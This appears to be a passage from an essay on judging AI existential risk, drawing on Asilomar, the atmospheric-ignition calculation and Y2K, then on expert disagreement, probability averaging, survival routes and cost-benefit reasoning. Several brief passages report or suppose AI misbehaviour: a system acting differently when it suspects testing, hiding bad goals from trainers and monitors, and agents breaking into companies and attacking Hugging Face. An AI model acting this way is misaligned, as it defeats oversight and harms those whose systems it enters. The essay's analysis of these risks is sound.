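In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics, made a toxin or caused cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that they all did. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that work should resume under strict rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments remained off limits.

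MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace, who later led the AI surveys. The study set out to check whether Asilomar was the triumph of foresight that people sometimes call it, and what it might teach people about AI. The scientists did act early, but there was apparently no disaster to prevent. Berg himself accepts that the people who saw no risk were right. He wrote that after hundreds of millions of experiments, nobody had documented any hazard to public health.

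Officials loosened the rules as evidence accumulated. In January 1980, they lowered the safety requirements for many experiments on one laboratory strain of bacteria used in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by then most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them.

So the precaution was unnecessary, as far as anyone can tell, and it had drawbacks. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health at the time, wrote in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" by limiting experiments. LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee that oversaw the rules, estimates in the book's foreword that they delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks a major problem was that the first rules, from 1976, had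 no clear process for revision. Berg and Singer remember the rules being relaxed in good time, but Walters notes that by early 1979 Singer was complaining that the process was too slow.

This verdict is unusually clear because biologists ran so many experiments. If a hundred million independent experiments cause no accident, the average accident rate is very probably below three in a hundred million. A century without an AI takeover would be more like a single trial. People use today's AI systems millions of times a day without catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about much more capable systems. An AI might also suspect it is being tested and behave differently, which bacteria can't do. And the US government could enforce its rules on early gene research by withholding money, since it funded most of that work, whereas private companies fund the most advanced AI.

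### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The heat from that fusion would then cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe estimated that this was very unlikely. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists couldn't completely rule out such a fire when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

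Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report the following year. A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it, so they calculated a ratio:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The physicists found that the safety factor stayed above 1, even though they assumed the worst wherever they were uncertain. Hot air gives off X-rays, which carry energy away because the surrounding atmosphere is transparent to them. But the safety factor fell at high temperatures, and they ended by calling for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

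In the 1950s, measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's account, igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than the oceans contain.

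The calculation prevented nothing, since the danger was physically impossible, but it took little effort and nobody could have known the answer without doing it. It is harder to judge whether the physicists should have tested the bomb when they did. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because their conclusions at the time of the test depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the earlier uncertainty to make his later confidence more convincing.

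Nobody can do a comparable calculation for AI. Physicists could reduce their problem to two rates, and they understood the forces involved well. There is no formula for the goals that training will produce, and an AI system, unlike nitrogen, might respond to people's defences.

### Unnecessary or unreasonable?

People looking back on such cases tend to make two mistakes. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate how predictable a known outcome was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person deciding could have known. Someone who calls the Asilomar scientists foolish because no epidemic followed may be making both mistakes. Walters concludes that biologists in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm. Their precaution was unnecessary but reasonable, like fire insurance on a house that never burns down.

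Outcome bias can also make reckless people look wise. The first atomic bomb didn't ignite the atmosphere, but this doesn't show that it was right to explode it before anyone had measured nitrogen fusion. If companies race to build superintelligence and nothing terrible happens, they may have judged the risk correctly, or they may have risked everyone's lives and been lucky.

Quiggin published his doubts about Y2K in September 1999, so he can't easily be accused of hindsight. He argues that much of the spending was unreasonable even at the time. Consultants had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, he says, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. This was good evidence, but if the expected number for 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. The consultants'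 prediction would then imply five or six in 2000. Repairs that organisations had already made may also partly explain why 1999 was quiet.

Quiggin also explains why sensible officials might overspend. Those who advised waiting would get little credit if they were right, and blame or even a lawsuit if they were wrong. Safety researchers are similarly protected, since they can credit their work if no catastrophe comes. Competition gives AI companies the opposite incentive, to spend too little on safety.

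### Could safety work do harm?

Unnecessary precautions can make things worse as well as waste money. The Senate committee warned that Y2K repairs could introduce new faults, and that organisations had suddenly given outsiders access to systems that only trusted insiders had used. Safety research can also help people build dangerous technology. The Oak Ridge tests that helped rule out an atmospheric fire also included light isotopes, to inform Teller's plans for a hydrogen bomb.

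The clearest example in AI is Christiano's work on learning from human feedback. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The company used the method in ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success brought a surge of investment in AI. Alignment research therefore probably sped up the development of the systems that alignment researchers worry about. But companies also used the method to train models to refuse many harmful requests, and they had strong commercial reasons to develop something like it anyway.

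Safety concerns have also led people to build AI companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and their company now competes to build the most capable models. This puts more competitive pressure on other companies, but it also lets safety researchers study powerful systems early. Safety work can also slow development, as when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

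Safety advocates might also promote bad policy, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. The Asilomar rules partly support this worry, because they made it harder to learn how dangerous the experiments were. A ban on training more capable AI could likewise keep researchers from learning whether such systems are easy to align. But the Asilomar rules caused a fairly short delay, and officials relaxed them when the evidence changed. Berg also believes that scientists won the public's trust by raising the risks themselves, and points out that they avoided restrictive national laws.

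Whether safety work has sped up AI overall depends on what companies would have done without it. If they would have found a substitute for training on human feedback within a few months, alignment researchers brought ChatGPT forward by a few months at most. If finding one would have taken several years, the researchers gave up time in which other safety research could have advanced. Companies' internal records from around 2020 could help settle this by showing who else was working on similar methods and how close they were to succeeding.

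## How should an outsider weigh experts who disagree this much?

Few outsiders will ever see companies' internal records, and most cannot test an AI model or check a theorem, so they have to judge the experts instead. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert merely knows the evidence, the arguments and what leading researchers make of them. AI risk has plenty of experts in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet say who qualifies in the stronger sense, because that would require knowing whose beliefs about a future catastrophe are true.

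Each group that claims expertise knows a different part of the question:

| Group | Knows most about | Knows less about |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How training works and what current methods can do | How governments and rival companies behave under pressure |
| Safety researchers | How models misbehave, and the arguments about goals and power | How quickly institutions adapt to a new technology |
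| Philosophers | Whether the steps of the argument follow from one another | What training will actually produce |
| Forecasters | How often predicted upheavals happen, and how to put numbers on doubt | The technical details of AI |

An engineer who designs neural networks has no special knowledge of whether states would agree to slow AI development. Any expert's P(doom) therefore includes guesses about matters outside their field, and an outsider will often learn more by asking each group of experts about the parts of the argument they have studied.

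### Goldman's tests

Goldman suggests that a layperson compare rival experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments help most where a layperson can check them. Anyone can see that power could be useful to an AI without the AI seizing it. Whether training gives a model moral restraints is a question for specialists, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for laypeople to settle such questions themselves. Goldman describes an indirect way to judge. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no answer, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't follow the rebuttals. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. This method doesn't show which side knows more about AI risk, because in the 2023 adversarial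 collaboration each side could describe the other's case accurately and hardly anyone conceded.

Outsiders can't use credentials to decide which experts to trust. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree about existential risk from AI, and designing neural networks is a different skill from predicting what a superintelligence would do.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best test, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check. Only astronomers can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Some predictions about AI progress can now be checked this way, and specialists have done somewhat better than superforecasters. That is a reason to give specialists some trust on how capable AI will become, but much less on whether it will take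 over, because nobody has a track record on that question and accuracy on short-run questions has so far had almost no correlation with people's long-run fears.

### Incentives and self-selection

An expert with a reason to mislead deserves less trust than a rival with none. Goldman cites a study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

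Both sides of the dispute over AI have motives that could bias them. A company can impress investors by calling its product dangerously powerful, and strict licensing might keep out smaller rivals. Safety researchers would lose grants if everyone decided the danger was imaginary. But companies also profit when the public thinks AI is safe, engineers would rather not believe their work could kill people, and academics who compete with safety researchers for money have a reason to belittle them. Goldman points out that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a layperson to detect, because the experts who might expose it have it too. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what laypeople should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are.

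An outsider can partly address this by looking for statements that go against the speaker's own interests or views. Coxon gave up a well-paid job to warn about AI. Turner disavowed the importance of his own theorems on power-seeking, and Nanda, though worried about extinction, showed that a famous shutdown experiment was weaker evidence than it looked. Self-interest explains these statements poorly. Some of them support the concern and others weaken the case for it, so they can help an outsider judge particular claims but not choose a side.

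People in a field can agree because of who chose to join it, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 10,000 researchers hear a worthless argument for AI risk, 2% find it convincing, and those 200 become safety researchers. Almost everyone in the field will believe in the danger, just as they would if the argument were good. An outsider could learn more from the 2% figure than from the opinions of the 200, but in reality nobody has counted the people who heard the argument and weren't convinced. Selection may work the other way at AI companies, because some people who fear AI refuse to build it.

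Selection doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since people who are afraid of cancer also go into cancer research. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said specialists might overestimate the risk and that superforecasters might know too little about it. To separate these explanations, a university could randomly assign volunteers to a term's course on AI risk that includes the sceptics' case, or to a course on something else. If the people who studied AI risk became much more worried than the others, knowledge would explain part of the gap between specialists and superforecasters.

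### A thousand experts with one source

The number of experts who hold a view matters only to the extent that they reached it independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and uses Bayes' rule to show that the followers add nothing. For two experts, X and Y, who both say that a danger is serious:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(X says so | serious) / P(X says so | not serious) × P(Y agrees with X | serious) / P(Y agrees with X | not serious)

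Suppose the odds that a danger is serious start even, and expert X calls a danger serious 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't. X's warning moves the odds to 4 to 1, a credence of 80%. If expert Y is equally reliable and independent, Y's agreement moves them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If Y always repeats X, Y's agreement is equally likely whether X is right or wrong, so the credence stays at 80%, however many such followers agree. Someone who repeats X only 40% of the time, but does so equally often whether X is right or wrong, also adds nothing. Y's opinion is further evidence only if Y had some chance of noticing X's mistake.

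In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly describes how the philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who had trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly says that a pupil who believes something because a teacher does may well be right, but that the pupil's belief isn't a second piece of evidence.

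Many safety researchers have read the same few authors, and some rely on the same funders. Sceptics have common sources too, including teachers who remember earlier predictions about AI that came to nothing. A standard statistical formula shows how much this matters. If r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, an average of n estimates is only as reliable as an average of this many independent ones:

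effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If experts' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand experts provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and another 9,000 would barely help. This makes Grace's respondents who had thought little about AI risk more useful than they look, because their answers are more independent than a safety researcher's, though less informed. Their median was also 5%, and most of them had probably not taken that figure from the safety literature.

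### When equals disagree

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two equally able people have the same evidence and still disagree. Adam Elga defends the equal-weight view, which holds that each person should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. David Christensen is sympathetic to this view.

Two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race, and each sees a different horse win. It seems clear that neither should stay confident. Suppose one of them could reasonably feel 70% sure of being right in each such dispute. After enough disputes, that person could conclude, without ever checking a result, that the other was a worse judge of races, which is absurd.

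Kelly agrees about the race but rejects the equal-weight view in general, because it makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and one person reads it correctly while the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, just as they should if the evidence had supported 80%. If two people both misread evidence that supports 30%, and start at 70% and 90%, then under the same view they would both be entitled to 80% after comparing answers.

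Kelly thinks people should consider both the evidence and the fact that others read it differently. A mathematician with a correct proof should become less sure of it when one colleague after another calls it unsound, but the proof still counts for something. Kelly had earlier gone further, arguing in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) that disagreement with an equal is not in itself a reason to change one's mind. Weatherson points out another problem with the equal-weight view in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013): able philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it.

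Kelly accepts that someone who knows only the two opinions may reasonably split the difference. But a reader who can follow some of the arguments has more to go on. If they see why counting possible goals proves little, they can give less weight to an expert whose alarm rests on such a count. They can also give less weight to an expert who thinks AI will never take access without being asked, if they know that agents broke into real companies. The reader should still be modest, because experts may have a good answer to an objection that looks decisive after an hour's reading.

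Kelly also discusses a friend who calculates that each diner's share of a restaurant bill is more than the whole bill. The others can ignore that answer, however good the friend's arithmetic usually is. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion. An outsider can largely discount that estimate, even though it isn't impossible like the friend's answer, because nobody knows enough about future AI to be so sure.

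### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

When Kelly describes splitting the difference, he takes the ordinary average (arithmetic mean) of two credences, so an agnostic at 50% and an atheist at 10% meet at 30%. The same average of the adversarial collaboration's final medians, 20% and 0.12%, is 10.06%.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a very different answer:

1. Convert each probability to odds. 20% is 1 to 4, and 0.12% is about 1 to 832.
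2. Multiply 4 by 832 and take the square root, which is about 57.7.
3. Convert odds of 1 to 57.7 back into a probability, 1/58.7, or about 1.7%.

The arithmetic mean depends on differences. Because 0.12% is nearly zero, the result is about half of the larger number. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it also matters how many times smaller the sceptics' figure is. Changing one number at a time shows the effect:

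| Concerned group | Sceptics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.001% | 10.0% | 0.16% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

If the sceptics had said 0.001%, the geometric mean would have been about a tenth as large, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed. The sceptics' own forecasts varied by far more than that change in their estimate, so the geometric mean depends heavily on differences between small probabilities that even practised forecasters can't reliably tell apart.

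The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for cases in which one expert is roughly right and the listener can't tell which. The listener is then equally likely to face a 20% risk or a 0.12% risk, which averages to 10.06%. The essay also shows that the geometric mean can give inconsistent answers. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric method gives every outcome 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

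Readers of the essay replied that geometric averages have predicted better on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One suggested an explanation, using a model in which experts watch the same evidence build up but stop at different times. Those who watch longest tend to make the most extreme forecasts, so giving extreme forecasts more influence helps. Another reader imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

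The arithmetic mean seems the better starting point for the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. Both groups discussed the same material but interpreted it through different views of how the world changes, and one of those views may be wrong. Extreme forecasts would deserve extra influence if the sceptics had seen more of the evidence. Equal weights are harder to defend, because the organisers chose the two groups for their opposing views. If an outsider gives the sceptics three quarters of the weight, the arithmetic mean is 5.1%.

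Neither average is right when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each makes an independent discovery that lowers their credence to 25%. Someone who learns of both discoveries should be at 10%, lower than either expert's figure.

### If the argument may be confused

The forecasters in both groups assumed that the question made sense. An outsider may suspect that Müller and Cannon, or other critics of the argument's concepts, are right. To include that doubt, call the standard argument sound if its terms keep their meanings and its steps really do support serious concern. Then:

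risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(unsound) × risk if unsound

Suppose a reader gives the argument a 40% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 20% if it is and 1% if it isn't. The total risk is 8% + 0.6% = 8.6%. If the reader gives the argument only a 5% chance of being sound, the total is 1% + 0.95% = 1.95%, and nearly half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. The more confident a reader is that the argument is unsound, the more their total depends on the risk they assign in that case.

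Entering zero for those cases would be a mistake, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, as when an astrologer correctly predicts a stock-market crash. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that even if superintelligence is an incoherent idea, AI with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity. People might also use AI to seize permanent power, or gradually hand control to it. A reader who thinks all of this very unlikely can enter 0.01% instead of 1%, but that is a claim about the world and needs its own evidence.

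The method works only if people can define the outcome without the disputed concepts, as Christiano did for a takeover. An expert who says 20% may also have already lowered the figure because the argument might be muddled, in which case a reader who lowers it again for that reason counts the same doubt twice.

### Four routes to survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity would survive AI, instead of how AI would destroy it. They think this puts a fairer burden on sceptics, who usually criticise stories of destruction without defending a story of their own. They describe four routes:

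1. **Technical plateau:** Scientists never learn to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
2. **Cultural plateau:** People ban the research that would lead to such AI.
3. **Alignment:** Such AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

Humanity needs only one route to work. The risk is therefore the chance that the technical plateau fails, multiplied by the chance that each later route fails given that all the earlier ones have. The paper works through several sets of invented numbers, including these:

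| Person | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and his co-authors think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable, because every route faces serious obstacles. Companies are spending heavily to get past any technical plateau, and a ban would need worldwide agreement. AI systems might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

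That last obstacle depends on the period they chose, a few thousand years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 7% chance of failing within 75 years but an 86% chance within 2,000, so their figures are not comparable with forecasts for 2100. Their definition of destruction is also unusual. It includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and people's loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but it leaves out a future in which AI holds political control and people keep a good deal of personal freedom. That future could still be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense.

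Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier failures into account, as the method requires. But the result also depends on how an author divides up the question. The paper mentions other ways to survive, such as hostile AI systems keeping one another in check, and treats most of them as special cases of the four routes. Counting one of them as a fifth route with a 50% chance of working would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. Someone who gives 50% to each of the six steps of the standard argument gets 1.6%. A person who says "fifty-fifty" out of ignorance can therefore get any of these figures, depending on which list they use.

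The routes may also fail together. An AI system that can hide bad goals from the people who train it can probably hide them from the people who monitor it. If oversight fails 80% of the time when alignment has failed, and the other routes stay at 50%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 10%.

The error can be much larger for an outsider who can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist. Averaging their answers route by route gives each route a 50% chance of failing, and so a risk of 6.25%. Averaging their final answers gives 32.8%, which is correct if each is equally likely to be right. If the technical plateau failed, that would be strong evidence for the pessimist, and the outsider's credence that the pessimist is right should rise from 50% to 90%. The chance that a ban would then fail too is 82%, well above the 50% that the outsider wrote down.

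## What is it reasonable to do while the dispute is open?

Someone who can't decide between a 6% risk and a 33% risk may not need to, because an AI precaution can be worth taking across a wide range of probabilities. People who support it need to agree only that the true figure falls somewhere in that range. Similarly, two people who disagree about the chance of rain can both take an umbrella, because an umbrella is light and getting soaked is unpleasant.

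### The probability at which the answer changes

A standard rule in economics says that a measure is worthwhile when:

probability of harm × size of harm × share of the risk removed > cost

To use it, someone has to put a price on the harm. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, according to Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*. Suppose the US government is considering a testing programme that costs $34 billion, or about $100 per American, and removes a thousandth of the risk that AI kills everyone. The table uses the two final medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, and a figure in between:

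| Probability of extinction | Expected benefit per American | Worth $100? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $12 | No |
| 2% | $200 | Yes |
| 20% | $2,000 | Yes |

The decision changes when the estimated probability of the danger is $100 ÷ ($10 million × 0.001), or 1%. People who estimate it at 2% and people who estimate it at 20% should vote the same way, because both estimates are above 1%.

The threshold depends just as much on how well the programme works. If it removed a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and the median sceptic should support it too. If it removed a ten-thousandth, the threshold would rise to 10%. If the government counted everyone on Earth, at $10 million per life, the original threshold would fall to about 0.04%.

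Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than a year of American output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even counting only people alive today. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. He starts by assuming that spending could eliminate half the risk, which nobody has measured.

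A measure can also pass this test without being the best use of the money. At a 20% risk, and counting everyone on Earth, the $34 billion programme would cost about $21,000 for each life it could be expected to save. Insecticide-treated bed nets can save a life from malaria for about $5,000. A donor who believes both figures and cares only about people alive today should buy the bed nets.

### How much the future adds

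Longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born, reply that extinction would also prevent all future lives. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support 10^16 more lives, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations contain three errors.

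One is that they treat survival as something people can secure once. For those 10^16 lives to exist, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires an extinction risk of no more than about two in a million per century.

Another objection to these arguments is that they ignore other dangers. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is 4 at a 20% risk and 99 at 1%. If people eliminated this century's risk but later centuries stayed as dangerous, the expected number would rise to 5 in the first case and 100 in the second, a gain of one century in both. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add a century if the risk is 1%, but only five years if it is 20%. Believing the risk is high therefore weakens this argument for reducing it, a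 result Thorstad develops in *High risk, low reward*.

The last mistake concerns population. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, as some demographers assume, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the risk may not stay constant. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Even a small chance of long survival greatly raises the value of surviving this century. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, that value is about 100,000 expected centuries, far more than the 4 or 99 under constant risk. Thorstad thinks the idea that risk is high now but will soon become permanently tiny, which he calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, needs much better support than it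 has received.

The reply shows that Thorstad's corrections do not settle the matter for anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously, but it makes the value of safety work depend on a guess about the very distant future. Governments can avoid that guess. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The case for the $34 billion programme did not count people not yet born, so whether it passes a cost-benefit test does not depend on whether Thorstad or his critics are right. Thorstad said in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) that existential threats still deserve to be taken seriously.

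### Objections to the rule

Critics object that the probabilities are invented. That is largely true, but people can use the rule without choosing a number. They can calculate the level of risk at which the decision would change, then judge whether the actual risk is above or below it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* applies this method to science as a whole and finds that the benefits of scientific progress outweigh the harms unless new dangers raise mortality by more than about 0.12%. From the 2022 tournament's forecasts, it derives increases of 0.002% to 0.04%. Superforecasters and biologists disagreed, but both groups' forecasts were below the threshold. Someone who refuses to give any number still has to choose, and a government that rejects the testing programme is acting as if the risk were under 1%.

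The objection is stronger when applied to the share of the risk that a programme removes. Nobody knows whether a given programme removes a thousandth of the risk or none of it, and some safety work may have increased the risk by speeding up AI. If a programme is as likely to add a thousandth as to remove it, its expected benefit is zero at every probability in the table.

Another complaint is that, under this rule, a very small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. In one example, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to torture a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the number he names is large enough, the rule requires you to pay. This is called Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

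Even a 0.12% risk from AI is about 1 in 830, which is too large to ignore as negligible, but the effect of a single measure may be small enough to ignore. By the median sceptic's estimate, the testing programme would lower the chance of extinction by little more than one in a million, so a person who ignores such small chances would reject it. Oddly, though, a government that followed this policy would reject every part of an effective plan if someone divided it into a thousand parts, because each part would look negligible.

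Philosophers have proposed other rules for these cases, including the one in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), but none is generally accepted. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that before acting on a remote danger, people should be able to put bounds on its probability and impact, and should look for other dangers with an expected loss at least as large. The mugger's threat fails that test because any passer-by could make an equally good one.

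The third objection is that delay also harms people. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts AI's substantial benefits with the lack of any consensus that it poses an existential risk. A lack of consensus doesn't make the risk zero, but the benefits should be weighed against it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive, who will die without superintelligence.

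About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who puts that risk at 20%, the delay would have to remove nearly 4% of it, which seems possible. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, a year's delay could not save lives on balance, because the whole risk is smaller than 0.75 points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to remove about 0.4% of the risk by the first person's estimate and over 60% by the second's.

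Economists set very different limits on acceptable extinction risk, depending on their assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner should allow transformative AI only if a one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk is below that limit, but nearly everyone else's in this dispute is above it.

### If the concern is mistaken

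Since nobody can prove which estimate is right, it helps to consider what downsides each strategy would have if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

| Strategy | If the concern is mistaken | If it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Research that also makes AI more reliable | Customers get better products | It helps, provided the methods still work on stronger systems |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Companies spend staff time, but catch hackers and ordinary faults | People get a warning, which they still have to act on |
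| Preparing the ability to slow down | Governments pay for inspectors and treaties they never use, or use them too early | They can stop while stopping is still possible |
| An immediate halt | Cures and growth arrive later, and countries that ignore the halt gain ground | It prevents catastrophe for as long as everyone complies |

The first two are easy to justify at 0.12%, because most of their benefits don't depend on existential risk. The same is true of much of the resilience policy that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Justifying a halt requires a high probability of catastrophe and some reason to think that rivals would stop too. Preparing to slow down is harder to justify than the first two but easier than a halt, and its value comes mainly from what people might learn later.

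### What waiting can buy

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open. It arises when a decision is hard to reverse and better evidence may arrive before anyone has to make it. The value of information is how much better people do, on average, by learning something before they choose.

Suppose a new AI system adds 10 units of value if it is safe and destroys 100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Testing it first loses 1 unit because of the delay.

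| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Release now | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |
| Wait, with a test that catches every dangerous system | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 |
| Wait, with a test that catches half of them | 9.5 − 2.5 − 1 = 6 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 9.5 − 5 − 1 = 3.5 |

Releasing the system looks worthwhile by itself, but waiting for the test is better if the test catches more than a fifth of dangerous systems. A pause in which nobody learns anything only delays the benefits of release.

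People can also learn by building AI systems. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that restraint now preserves the option of halting later, but judges the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught researchers a great deal and had caused no significant harm. That paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a tradeoff in when to do safety research. Knowledge gained early protects more of later development, but it may be out of date by the time stronger models arrive, and those models may make safety research more productive.

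*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that waiting for evidence is dangerous because the evidence may come when action has become more expensive or less effective. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management literature that waiting preserves a real option only if there is a credible right to act later and the loss in the meantime is limited. A government that plans to stop AI when it becomes dangerous doesn't have that option if it has no inspectors and no legal power to stop anyone.

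### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run it. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice".

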